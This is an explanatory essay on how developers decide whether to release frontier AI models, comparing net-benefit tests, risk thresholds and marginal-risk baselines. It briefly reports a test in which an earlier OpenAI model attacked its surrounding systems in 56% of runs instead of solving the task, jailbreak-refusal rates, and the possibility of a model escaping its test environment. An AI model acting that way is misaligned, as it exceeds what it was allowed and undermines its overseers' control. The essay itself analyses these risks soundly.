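# Counterfactual net-benefit tests for deploying powerful AI systems

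## What a release decision weighs

A counterfactual net-benefit test permits the release of an AI model only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, both measured against not releasing it. Whoever applies the test has to describe what would happen with and without the release. The test matters mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a handful of companies build at roughly the same pace.

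### How a model gets released, and who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a frontier model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, which begins with release. Before release, the developer tests what the model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. It adds safeguards (misuse filters, access limits and protection against theft) to reduce the harm the model can do. It then compares the results with its safety framework, the policy it has published on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

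The decision belongs mostly to the company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

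The role of governments is less settled. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes a voluntary US scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework.

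### The options

A developer has more options than releasing a model to everyone or withholding it, and one family of models went through most of them between April and July 2026. In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Selected defenders got a preview through Project Glasswing. This is an example of restricted access, in which chosen users get a model before, or instead of, everyone else.

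On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic then withdrew the models worldwide after a US export control order, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. The models were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that in over 99% of cases a new filter in Fable 5 stopped the trick that had prompted the order.

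In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, so it delayed the model, slowing development and expanding testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it announced a broad release, but only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

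A developer can also withhold a model permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over this option. Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

Open-weight models are at the other extreme, because anyone can download their parameters. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reach it through Anthropic's service, but nobody can withdraw a file from thousands of private computers. Users can also retrain the model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this can further weaken its safety protections.

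These options raise or lower benefits and harms together. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. It accepts that they catch some harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI expects Astra's checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. So a developer has to run the test separately for each option it is seriously considering.

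### Risk compared with what

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, the state of the world to which the release is compared. A model that can write a working attack on a common type of server may pose considerable absolute risk. If a free tool already writes the same attack, the model's marginal risk is close to zero compared with today's world, but may still be large compared with a world without AI.

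*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers like the marginal measure. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, so nobody can put a firm probability on one, but it is often possible to tell whether a new model makes an attack easier than the old tools did. The weakness is that the answer depends on the baseline, so a marginal risk figure is uninformative unless its baseline is stated. Companies use different baselines, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

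Much of the difference between the two measures comes from counterfactual availability, the extent to which people could get the same capability elsewhere if the developer withheld this model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open model that merely copies what is already cheap and accessible adds minimal risk. Availability also reduces the benefit of a release. If a hospital can buy an equally good model from a rival, it loses little when the developer withholds this one. A developer that counts the rival's model when estimating harm but not when estimating benefit will make almost any release look good.

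### The net-benefit test

Written out, the test is:

[benefit if released − benefit if withheld] − [harm if released − harm if withheld] > 0

Each of the four terms is an expected total for the whole world, not the developer's profits. A small chance of a large harm counts in proportion to its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50,000 deaths counts as 50 deaths.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that is good at computer security. If it does, defenders using AI will stop 100 serious break-ins per year that would otherwise have succeeded. If it doesn't, they will stop 70 with the other models on the market. Attackers using AI will carry out 40 serious break-ins per year with the release and 20 without it. The model passes the test because releasing it results in (100 − 70) − (40 − 20) = 30 − 20 = 10 fewer serious break-ins per year.

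If a rival releases a good defensive model first, defenders would stop 90 break-ins even without the new release. The net benefit becomes (100 − 90) − (40 − 20) = −10, so the new model fails the test even though it hasn't changed. This can happen in practice if the rival's model has strong misuse filters, because it then replaces much of the new release's benefit but little of its harm.

The "withheld" terms are easy to neglect, but a model can bring benefits and cause harm even if the developer doesn't release it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced using an unreleased version of Claude. Unreleased models also caused harm in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If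 a model can escape its test environment or a thief can copy it, some of the harm belongs in the "withheld" terms as well as the "released" ones.

### The safety-only test

Under a safety-only test, a developer or regulator sets a limit on risk, called a risk threshold, and permits any release that stays under it. The test doesn't consider benefits, so no benefit can justify a release above the threshold.

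OpenAI's decision on Astra, as described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), followed this pattern. The company first measured what the model could do. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On this and other evidence, OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. The category called for stronger safeguards, so OpenAI built and tested them. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

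OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the same document, OpenAI praises broad access and helping defenders, but neither is part of that standard. The document gives no number for "sufficiently", so an outsider cannot tell by how much Astra met the standard. A net-benefit test would also have required OpenAI to estimate how much defenders gain from Astra over the models they already have, and how much of the attackers' gain was available from someone else.

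Either of the two tests can bar a model that the other would allow. Suppose a regulator bars any model that attackers would use in more than 25 serious break-ins a year, even if they could have found help elsewhere.

Attackers would use a late imitator of existing products in 15 break-ins, which is under the limit, so it passes the safety-only test. Ten of the 15 would have happened anyway with other tools, but five would happen only because the imitator's filters are weak. Defenders already have better products, so they would stop only two more break-ins with this one. The net result is 2 − 5 = −3, so the imitator fails the net-benefit test.

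A much stronger model would be used in 60 break-ins, far over the limit, so it fails the safety-only test. Attackers would have managed 50 of those with rivals' models, so it adds ten, while defenders use it to stop 30 more than they otherwise could. On balance it prevents 20 break-ins (30 − 10) and passes the net-benefit test by a wide margin. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry about a real counterpart to this case, in which a company reports an unacceptably high level of risk but still justifies deployment.

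Some companies mix the two approaches. Anthropic says it aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise in Meta's framework to halt development of any model that reaches a critical threshold and that the company cannot make safer. Below that threshold, Meta weighs benefits along with risks.

### Why the choice of test matters in 2026

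When models could do little harm, the two tests rarely gave different results because most releases passed both, but that has changed. Anthropic credits its Mythos-class models with helping defenders secure critically important software and speeding up the development of new medicines. In the same announcement, it says that without safeguards people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage. Much of the good and much of the danger come from the same hacking skill, so a developer can't remove the dangerous part and keep the rest.

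A release also changes the competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the gap between leading US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually six to twelve months at most. With gaps that short, other developers would soon release comparable models anyway, so much of a release's effect, good or bad, is on when people get a capability and from whom.

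Two disputed questions follow. One is whether the benefits people lose when a developer holds a model back should count at all against the harm it might do. The other is whether a developer may take rivals' releases into account. They are separate questions, and the answers combine into four different rules:

| | Rivals' releases don't count | Rivals' releases count |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost benefits don't count** | Limit on absolute risk | Limit on marginal risk, measured against rivals' models |
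| **Lost benefits count** | All the model's benefits against all its harms | Counterfactual net-benefit test |

People often take positions on both rivals' conduct and lost benefits at once, without saying so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The first reason matters only if rivals' conduct counts, and the second only if lost benefits do. The third would satisfy even someone who cares only about safety, and Amodei adds that his company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

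It is hard to say whether any number of medical advances or prevented break-ins can make up for a chance of catastrophe, which might fall on people who never used the model. There is also a reason to take rivals' models into account, since withholding a capability that attackers already have protects nobody. But every developer can reason the same way. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how the total risk from all models can then become unacceptable, even though each new one looks only slightly riskier than those already available.

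## Whether benefits may offset the risk of catastrophe

A developer or regulator has to choose a decision rule before estimating anything, because the rule determines whether benefits matter. Of the three main options, pure weighing uses only the net-benefit test, even when one of the harms is a catastrophe. A fixed threshold is the safety-only test, which bars any release whose risk is above a set limit and ignores benefits. A threshold-first rule combines the two by barring releases above the limit and permitting those below it only if their benefits exceed their harms.

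### How the rules disagree

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at biology. Researchers could use it to find medicines faster, but someone could also use it to make a virus that kills 10 million people. A regulator has ruled that no release may add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of such a pandemic. The developer could release the model to everyone, only to laboratories it has vetted, or to everyone with crude filters. The filters block most research questions, but a determined attacker can sometimes get around them. The figures below are per year and compare each option with withholding the model.

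| | General release | Vetted laboratories only | General release with crude filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 5,000 | 1,500 | 20 |
| Added chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Net lives saved | 4,000 | 1,450 | −30 |
| Pure weighing | Permits | Permits | Bars |
| Fixed threshold | Bars | Permits | Permits |
| Threshold first | Bars | Permits | Bars |

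Pure weighing favours general release because it saves the most lives on balance. The fixed threshold bars general release and permits the other two options, but gives no basis for preferring the one that saves 1,450 lives over the one that loses 30. The threshold-first rule permits only the vetted-laboratory option. If the estimates are right, this option saves 2,550 fewer lives a year than general release, so anyone who defends a threshold has to explain why it justifies that loss.

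### The case for weighing everything

Supporters of pure weighing can argue that a death caused by a medicine coming a year late matters as much as a death caused by an attack. Under a rule that considers only attacks, no number of deaths from delay could justify deployment. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made a general version of this argument against the strong precautionary principle, which calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He rejected the principle because it leads "in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids every option. For example, withholding the biology model could leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives.

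People also routinely impose risks on others who never agreed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who is walking his dog when a driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. Such deaths are bound to happen in a large city, and people permit driving anyway. A rule against imposing any risk of death without consent would end driving and flying.

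A fixed threshold also makes tiny differences in risk decisive. If the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic, a release that adds a 1 in 99,000 chance fails even if it would save 5,000 lives, while one that adds a 1 in 101,000 chance passes even if it would save nobody.

Sunstein's argument and the driving example are good reasons to reject a ban on all risk, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 isn't such a ban. It allows ordinary risks and blocks only the rare release that could kill millions. The objection about tiny differences also applies to speed limits, which people accept anyway because a clear line is easier to enforce than a judgement about each driver.

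### When the worst case decides the answer

Pure weighing requires someone to estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how many people it would kill, and the result can depend on the least likely outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the pandemic, if it happens, kills 5 billion people instead of 10 million. The expected deaths from general release then rise from 1,000 to 5,990 a year (990 from the smaller pandemic and 5,000 from the larger one), so the release causes 990 more deaths a year than it prevents. This result depends on an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance. If the chance were one in ten million, the release would still pass, and nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart.

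The economist Martin Weitzman studied fat-tailed losses from climate change. A distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability falls slowly as the losses grow. Suppose a death toll ten times larger is only ten times less likely. Then disasters that kill thousands, tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of people all add the same amount to the expected harm, and the total keeps growing as long as larger disasters are possible. If the death toll has no upper limit, the expected harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

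Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, argued that cost-benefit analysis is less useful when existing knowledge is not enough to set a confident upper limit on losses. The expected value may then not be finite, even as knowledge improves. According to Weitzman, the fat tail of possible losses comes from uncertainty about the structure of the problem, which persists even after people update their beliefs. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

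AI seems to meet Weitzman's condition, since nobody can say with confidence how bad the worst misuse or loss of control would be. That doesn't mean withholding a model is always right. Withholding also has a fat tail if the model might have stopped a natural pandemic, and comparing one infinite loss with another gives no answer. A death toll also can't exceed the world's population, although the limit is much higher for people who count future generations. A net-benefit figure is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about the largest losses. A threshold depends less on those assumptions, because it requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is but not of how many people the worst version would kill.

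Another response to unknown probabilities is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis might support eliminating them anyway.

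Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes a case where the two methods give different results: the outcomes are extremely bad and science can't assign them probabilities. Economists call this lack of probabilities uncertainty, as opposed to risk. Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* traces the distinction to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both insisted on it in 1921.

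Even then it is hard to know what maximin implies, because the answer depends on a guess about the worst case with the model and the worst case without it. Maximin might rule out giving the biology model to vetted laboratories, because doing so carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of a pandemic and maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. Or it might favour releasing the model to everyone, if the worst natural pandemic without it would be deadlier than the worst pandemic with it.

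Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a milder principle, that it makes sense to take precautions when a catastrophe is possible. He argues partly that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. A company with a finished model is in a similar position, since revenue starts at release and the catastrophe may never come.

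This gives even a supporter of pure weighing a reason to want a threshold, as protection against bad estimates. In the original example, where the pandemic kills 10 million people, general release does more harm than good if the true chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 2,000. That is only five times the developer's estimate, and it is easy to be wrong by that much about an event that has never happened.

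### Whether small benefits add up

Some philosophers would object to deciding only by weighing benefits against harms, even if the developer knew every probability. T. M. Scanlon imagined that electrical equipment has fallen on a man, Jones, in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is getting extremely painful shocks, and rescuers can't free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and Scanlon asked whether they should wait until it ends.

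On Scanlon's theory, contractualism, they should rescue him now. An action is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on their own behalf. No single viewer loses anything comparable to an hour of shocks, so the number of viewers makes no difference. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts, perhaps half-joking, that most people would share Scanlon's conviction. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the less contentious example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache.

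Refusing to add up burdens across people is hard to defend when each person's burden is nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an example from Derek Parfit in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If you compare people one at a time, the single person has the strongest complaint, so contractualism seems to recommend letting the million suffer. Some contractualists accept this conclusion, and others try to explain why the complaints are really equal.

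A compromise called partial aggregation avoids both extremes. The philosopher Tomi Francis defines it as the view that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can.

Under partial aggregation, the kind of benefit matters as well as the amount. The biology model saves lives, so partial aggregation allows those lives to be weighed against deaths in a pandemic. If the model's main benefit were saving a billion office workers ten minutes a day, a supporter of partial aggregation could refuse to count that against even one death. If a developer combines lives, convenience and revenue into a single figure, no one can apply this distinction.

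### Who bears the risk and who gains

Contractualists have had to explain why driving is permissible, since the complaint of someone killed in a crash is stronger than anyone else's complaint about having to walk. Scanlon originally judged principles with hindsight, which seems to rule out driving. He later changed his mind and credited Johann Frick, who judges a principle by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

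Rüger describes an example from Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. With hindsight, the children who die have the strongest complaint, which favours the vaccine that paralyses. But if full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99 instead of 8. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine because it is in every child's interest.

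The same reasoning can support releasing the biology model. In a world of 8 billion people, general release raises the average person's yearly chance of dying in a pandemic by 1 in 8 million and gives them a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being saved by a new medicine. The average person is better off on balance. But suppose the medicines reach only the richest billion people, while the virus can reach everyone. The totals stay the same, so pure weighing still favors release, even though 7 billion people bear a risk and get nothing for it.

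The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example about flying. Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology, lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about, and falling debris kills him. Even before the accident, flying exposed him to risk without any prospect of benefit. One reply is that Jeb benefits from living under a broader principle that lets everybody pursue their own goals, even if this exposes others to small risks.

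That reply is less convincing for a frontier model than for a flight path. Only a handful of companies have the freedom to release such a model, and most of the people at risk will never be able to exercise that freedom. Sharing the gains more widely, such as by making the medicines cheap in poor countries, would answer more of their complaint.

Rüger thinks Frick's approach gives too much weight to ignorance of who will be harmed. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weakest box or injure the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you know that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualism requires you to save her by letting him injure the others. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage's expected value is about 9.6 if the villain kills one person and about 9.5 if he injures 25, so Frick's approach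 favors letting him kill. Rüger can't see why hiding the victim's identity should change the answer. The problem matters for AI because nobody can name the victims of a future attack.

Known beneficiaries create the opposite problem. Suppose an early release would certainly save ten patients with a rare disease but would cause 1,000 expected deaths spread across the world's population. Each patient has a far stronger claim in advance than anyone facing a 1 in 8 million risk, so Frick's approach seems to favour release. Francis objects that judging by prospects in advance gives implausible priority to identified people. He argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people, even if this means failing to save a few from certain harm.

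### Where a threshold comes from

Comparing individual prospects also leaves out whether people die one at a time or all at once. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 8 million for everyone on Earth could mean 1,000 separate deaths a year or a pandemic that kills 10 million people once in 10,000 years, and each person's prospects would be the same in both cases.

Some regulators set disproportionately strict limits on large accidents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. If the rule kept expected deaths constant, the limit for the larger accident would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

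Any threshold above zero reflects a judgement about benefits. The regulator in the biology example accepts up to 100 expected deaths a year from a release, which would make no sense if releases did no good. Koessler and colleagues argue that the common advice to disregard benefits once a risk is unacceptable applies only when someone uses a threshold. They say that whoever sets the threshold should always take benefits into account, and that greater benefits justify a less strict limit.

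Much of the disagreement between supporters of pure weighing and supporters of a threshold is about when risks are weighed against benefits and who weighs them. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that the risk was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues warn that such a limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of the risk.

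Acceptable risk levels vary widely across existing industries, so there is no single level to copy for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Few regulators have worked out a level from costs and benefits. Shipping regulators did so by using airline revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies one death, then applying that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues see a problem with using this method for AI, because company revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

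UK nuclear regulation sets two limits on the yearly risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Operators can't use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit.

Koessler and colleagues do not recommend a strict limit on AI risk because risk estimates are still too unreliable. They want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, because tests can measure capabilities more dependably. A company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, but crossing it would not settle the company's decision. They even accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its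 own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write, "Intolerable risks are absolute." They see no benefit that could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid such risks. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. Meta's framework also applies a threshold before weighing risks against benefits.

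Raman and colleagues would also leave a margin of safety by setting the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". For biological and similar weapons, a model would exceed the limit if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives. Some thresholds should disregard a model's safeguards, because attackers can get around them. If the range of uncertainty in a test result overlaps the limit, the developer should run a larger study. The proposal would not ban all risk, because a small detectable increase may be tolerable.

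However, their definition of intolerable risk is very broad. It covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms. An absolute bar is easier to defend for mass death than for economic loss, because large enough gains could at least partly compensate for economic loss.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal that reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford, is more open to weighing benefits against risk. It says that risk managers should consider the benefits people lose if a developer doesn't deploy a system, and that benefits might qualify even a high-risk system for release. For now, though, it recommends that the standard focus on harm, because nobody can yet predict how much a single system will contribute to curing cancer or weigh economic growth against deaths from terrorism. But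 leaving benefits out until someone can measure them amounts to counting them as zero, unless whoever sets the limit has already allowed for them.

Whoever sets the limit also has to act on behalf of the people at risk, since nobody can ask 8 billion people for their consent. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk society accepts. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also give this task to regulators acting through democratic processes, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues want companies to publish explicit limits until regulators act, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They say a company that departs from other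 industries' norms should justify it, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Democratic approval is only a partial substitute for consent, because a government represents its own citizens and a pandemic would cross borders.

Most companies have not published such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, without stating how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but gave no maximum, and a company could make that promise under any of the three rules.

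## Working out what happens if the model is withheld

The net-benefit test compares a release with a world nobody can observe, so the developer has to estimate that world. The developer first chooses a baseline, and this choice can change the result more than anything they learn by testing the model.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a company has built a model that could help attackers black out a power grid. The invented figures below show how much the model adds to the yearly chance of such an attack, depending on the baseline.

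| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0 points |
| Models of 2023 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.8 points |
| The company's previous model | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 point |
| Rivals' current models | 3.6% | 4.0% | 0.4 points |
| Rivals' expected models | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1 points |

The last row has a higher chance with the new model because rivals' future models add to the risk whether or not the company releases its own.

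In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

A comparison with no modern AI shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, which a regulator needs to know to decide whether the total risk has become too high. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the frequency of similar past events, case studies and incident reports, then adds language models to the scenario. This baseline is misleading when the decision is about one release, because it attributes the whole industry's effect to that release. It also doesn't work for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. That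 can't happen without AI, so there is no earlier risk to subtract.

Assessments from different years are easier to compare if each one measures the new model against models from the same past year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, Anthropic used 2023 as the baseline for its initial risk assessments. The Forum notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if grid operators have replaced their most vulnerable software since 2023, a 2023 baseline overstates the risk that would exist today without the new model.

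A company can easily compare a new model with its previous one because it has full access to both. However, the size of the change depends on how often the company releases models. A company that releases a slightly better model every month will always look safer than one that makes the same progress in a single yearly release. The comparison also ignores rivals and treats the previous model as acceptable even if it wasn't.

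Rivals' current models are a better guide to what people would use tomorrow if the company withheld its model, but the company may know little about them. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model was dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. A rival's model is harder to judge because public claims may exaggerate its abilities and the rival may keep some safeguards secret. Both problems make the rival's model look more dangerous than it is, so the new release seems to add less risk than it does.

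The company can test a rival's model directly if its weights are open. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, which users can reach only through the company's service. Two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so at least on that test, gpt-oss-120b added little to what anyone could already download.

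Using rivals' expected models as the baseline shows how much difference the release will make in the long run. This baseline relies on a forecast, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

The net-benefit test should use as its baseline what would actually happen if the developer withheld the model. That includes the company's older models if they are still available, rivals' current models, and rivals' future models from the date they are likely to appear. A developer can also report risk against a pre-AI baseline, so readers can see the total risk. Alaga and Chen want developers to say clearly which type of baseline they use.

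Whatever the baseline, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

### Adjusting for what people could get elsewhere

The gross benefit of a release is everything good that people would do with the new model. They could have done some of it with other models, and that fraction is the replaced share of the benefit. Subtracting it leaves the benefit that exists only because of the release. The same reasoning applies to harm:

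added benefit = gross benefit × (1 − replaced share of benefit)

added harm = gross harm × (1 − replaced share of harm)

Suppose defenders would use a computer-security model to stop 60 serious break-ins a year, but could have stopped half of those with other tools. Attackers would use it in 25 break-ins a year, a fifth of which would have happened anyway. The added benefit is 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the added harm is 25 × 0.8 = 20, so the release prevents a net ten break-ins a year. If the developer adjusted only the harm, it would get 60 − 20 = 40, four times the correct figure.

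Assuming that rivals' models would replace the same share of the benefit and the harm is also a mistake. If they replaced 90% of both, the security model would prevent 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 break-ins on balance. Without any rivals, it would prevent 60 − 25 = 35. The second total is ten times the first, but the model passes the test either way. Rivals' models can change the result only if they replace different shares of the benefit and the harm.

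When a model is withheld, the share of its benefit that another model would replace often differs from the share of its harm. A rival's model with strong misuse filters would replace more of the benefit. A very large open-weight model can replace more of the harm, because running and retraining it takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which a well-funded criminal group might have when a small clinic doesn't.

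Nobody can measure these shares precisely, but a break-even analysis can show how much precision is needed by finding the value at which the decision changes. If the security model's added harm is 20 break-ins, the release breaks even when rivals replace two-thirds of the benefit, since 60 × 1/3 = 20. The developer then only has to judge whether the true share is above or below two-thirds.

### When the substitute arrives

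A rival's model can't replace any of the withheld model's benefit until it is released. Suppose nothing comparable is available today, but in four months a rival will release a model that replaces 80% of the benefit from then on. If the benefit is spread evenly over time, the share replaced in the first year is 8/12 × 80%, or about 53%. Over three years it is 32/36 × 80%, or about 71%. If the rival has only a 50% chance of releasing its model at all, the expected share for the first year falls to about 27%.

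The developer should count benefits and harms over the same period. Otherwise it could count benefits over the first few months, when nothing else would provide them, and harms over several years, when most would have happened anyway.

A few months' lead can also have lasting effects. If defenders get a model four months before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix many security flaws before attackers can find them with a similar model. The rival's later release doesn't undo those fixes.

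Estimates of how long substitutes take to arrive vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model that was then the best open-weight model at hacking. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. On another measure, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before it.

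Even a gap measured for one capability can become outdated quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but matched only models from before those gains. Anyone who had assumed a two-month gap would have wrongly counted on a substitute for the two closed models by then.

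### Whether attackers would use the substitute

Even when an equally capable model is available, attackers may not use it. Koessler and colleagues describe a relevant legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse of a rival's model to fully replace misuse of the withheld one, and they doubt that all three usually hold.

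If a model is withheld, attackers can switch to another one only if they know it can help them. They may not know, since information about dangerous abilities isn't always public. An attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of, so releasing the famous model or loosening its safeguards could still make an attack more likely to succeed.

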